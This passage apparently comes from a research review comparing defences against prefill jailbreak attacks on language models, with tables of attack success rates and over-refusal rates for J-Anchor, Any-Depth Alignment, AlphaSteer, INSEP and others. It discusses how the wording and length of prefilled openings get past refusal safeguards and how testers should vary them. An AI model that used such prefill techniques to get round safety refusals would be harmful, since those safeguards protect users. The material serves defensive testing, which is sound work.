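| None | 54.1–89.0% | 83.0–94.0% | 6.0–22.7% |
| AlphaSteer | 14.0–88.0% | 77.0–93.6% | 8.0–46.0% |
| ADA-RK | 0.0–9.4% | 0.0–14.5% | 37.6–48.0% |
| ADA-LP | 0.0–4.8% | 0.0–8.9% | 8.4–68.0% |
| J-Anchor | 0.0–3.8% | 0.0–2.5% | 6.4–26.7% |

Both versions of Any-Depth Alignment also stopped most attacks, and on some models they stopped slightly more than J-Anchor did. J-Anchor's clearer advantage was that it refused far fewer harmless requests on most models. On a fourth model, Qwen3 8B, the ASR with J-Anchor was 3.8% after the short prefill and 11.5% after the long one, measured on a single set of requests.

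In a control experiment on Gemma 4, Yang and colleagues replaced the refusal signal with random directions inside the model, and the ASR fell from 82.7% to 0.3%, almost as low as with J-Anchor. On the other three models, between 34.5% and 49.5% of the short prefills still succeeded after random changes. The low rate on Gemma is therefore weak evidence that restoring the refusal signal stopped the attack, because an ASR also falls when a disturbed model can no longer write a useful answer.

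### Why length cannot replace wording

The AlphaSteer results show why a tester should vary prefill length. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer reduced the ASR on one set of requests from 65.2% to 20.5% after the short prefill, so a tester using only that prefill would have reported a useful defence. After the 500-token prefill, the ASR was 89.8% with AlphaSteer and 90.4% without it.

However, a 25-token prefill begins with the same words as a 5-token prefill taken from the same text, so a defence that reacts to those words could pass at every length. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot has learned to stop whenever its answer begins with "Sure". It will refuse after "Sure, here is", after a longer sentence that names the novel, and perhaps after a whole paragraph that starts that way. It may still reveal the murderer after a short opening that begins "Chapter summary", and testing more lengths of the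 first text would not expose this weakness.

The measurements also suggest that wording and length matter in different ways. In the fail-closed test, the ASR on Llama 3 varied by only four percentage points between 5 and 25 tokens. In the test by Struppek and colleagues, the most successful kind of opening worked almost four times as often as generic agreement. These experiments used different models and requests, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that similar ASRs across lengths don't rule out large differences between kinds of opening.

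Longer prefills also differ in content. A prefill of a few tokens introduces an answer, one of 25 may restate the request, and one of 500 can include part of the answer. If a defence fails only at 500 tokens, the cause could be the distance from the request, the harmful content in the prefill, or both. A tester could separate these causes by comparing a long harmless introduction with a harmful one of the same length.

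The two dimensions also differ in what an attacker needs. Anyone can write a short opening, but an attacker usually needs another model without safeguards to produce 500 tokens of a harmful answer. An attacker with access to such a model may have little need to attack the target unless the target is more capable. Long prefills remain useful for testing whether a defence protects the whole answer or only its beginning.

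A thorough test would combine several kinds of opening with several lengths of each. Testing 23 kinds at five lengths would require 115 prefills per request, as many as Struppek and colleagues used to vary the wording alone. A smaller test could try every kind at one short length, then lengthen a few.

### The 2026 results side by side

The table below gives the main results. The figures in the last column count different things, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. None of them is an any-success rate over different kinds of opening.

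| Defence | Openings in the test | Overlap with training | What the figure counts | Result without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training, retrained for *INSEP* | Two forms, up to 11 short wordings | No pool of openings | Mean harm score, eight models | 0.339 and 0.003 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained for *INSEP* | The same | No pool of openings | Mean harm score, eight models | 0.339 and 0.161 |
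| INSEP | The same | 86 similar openings, with the test forms held out | Mean harm score, eight models | 0.339 and 0.036 |
| Output matching, Gautam and colleagues | 50 pairs, one opening per request | 23 kinds of opening, with new pairs in the test | Compliance added by the prefill | Llama 3.1 8B: 52.0% and 0.0%. Gemma 3 27B: 36.0% and 0.0% |
| Fail-closed training | One target string per request, cut at five lengths | No prefills in training | Mean ASR over five models and five lengths | 49.6% and 21.7% |
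| J-Anchor, Yang and colleagues | A short fixed prefill and a 500-token prefill | No training of the model | ASR for each length separately, three models | Short: 54.1–89.0% and 0.0–3.8%. Long: 83.0–94.0% and 0.0–2.5% |
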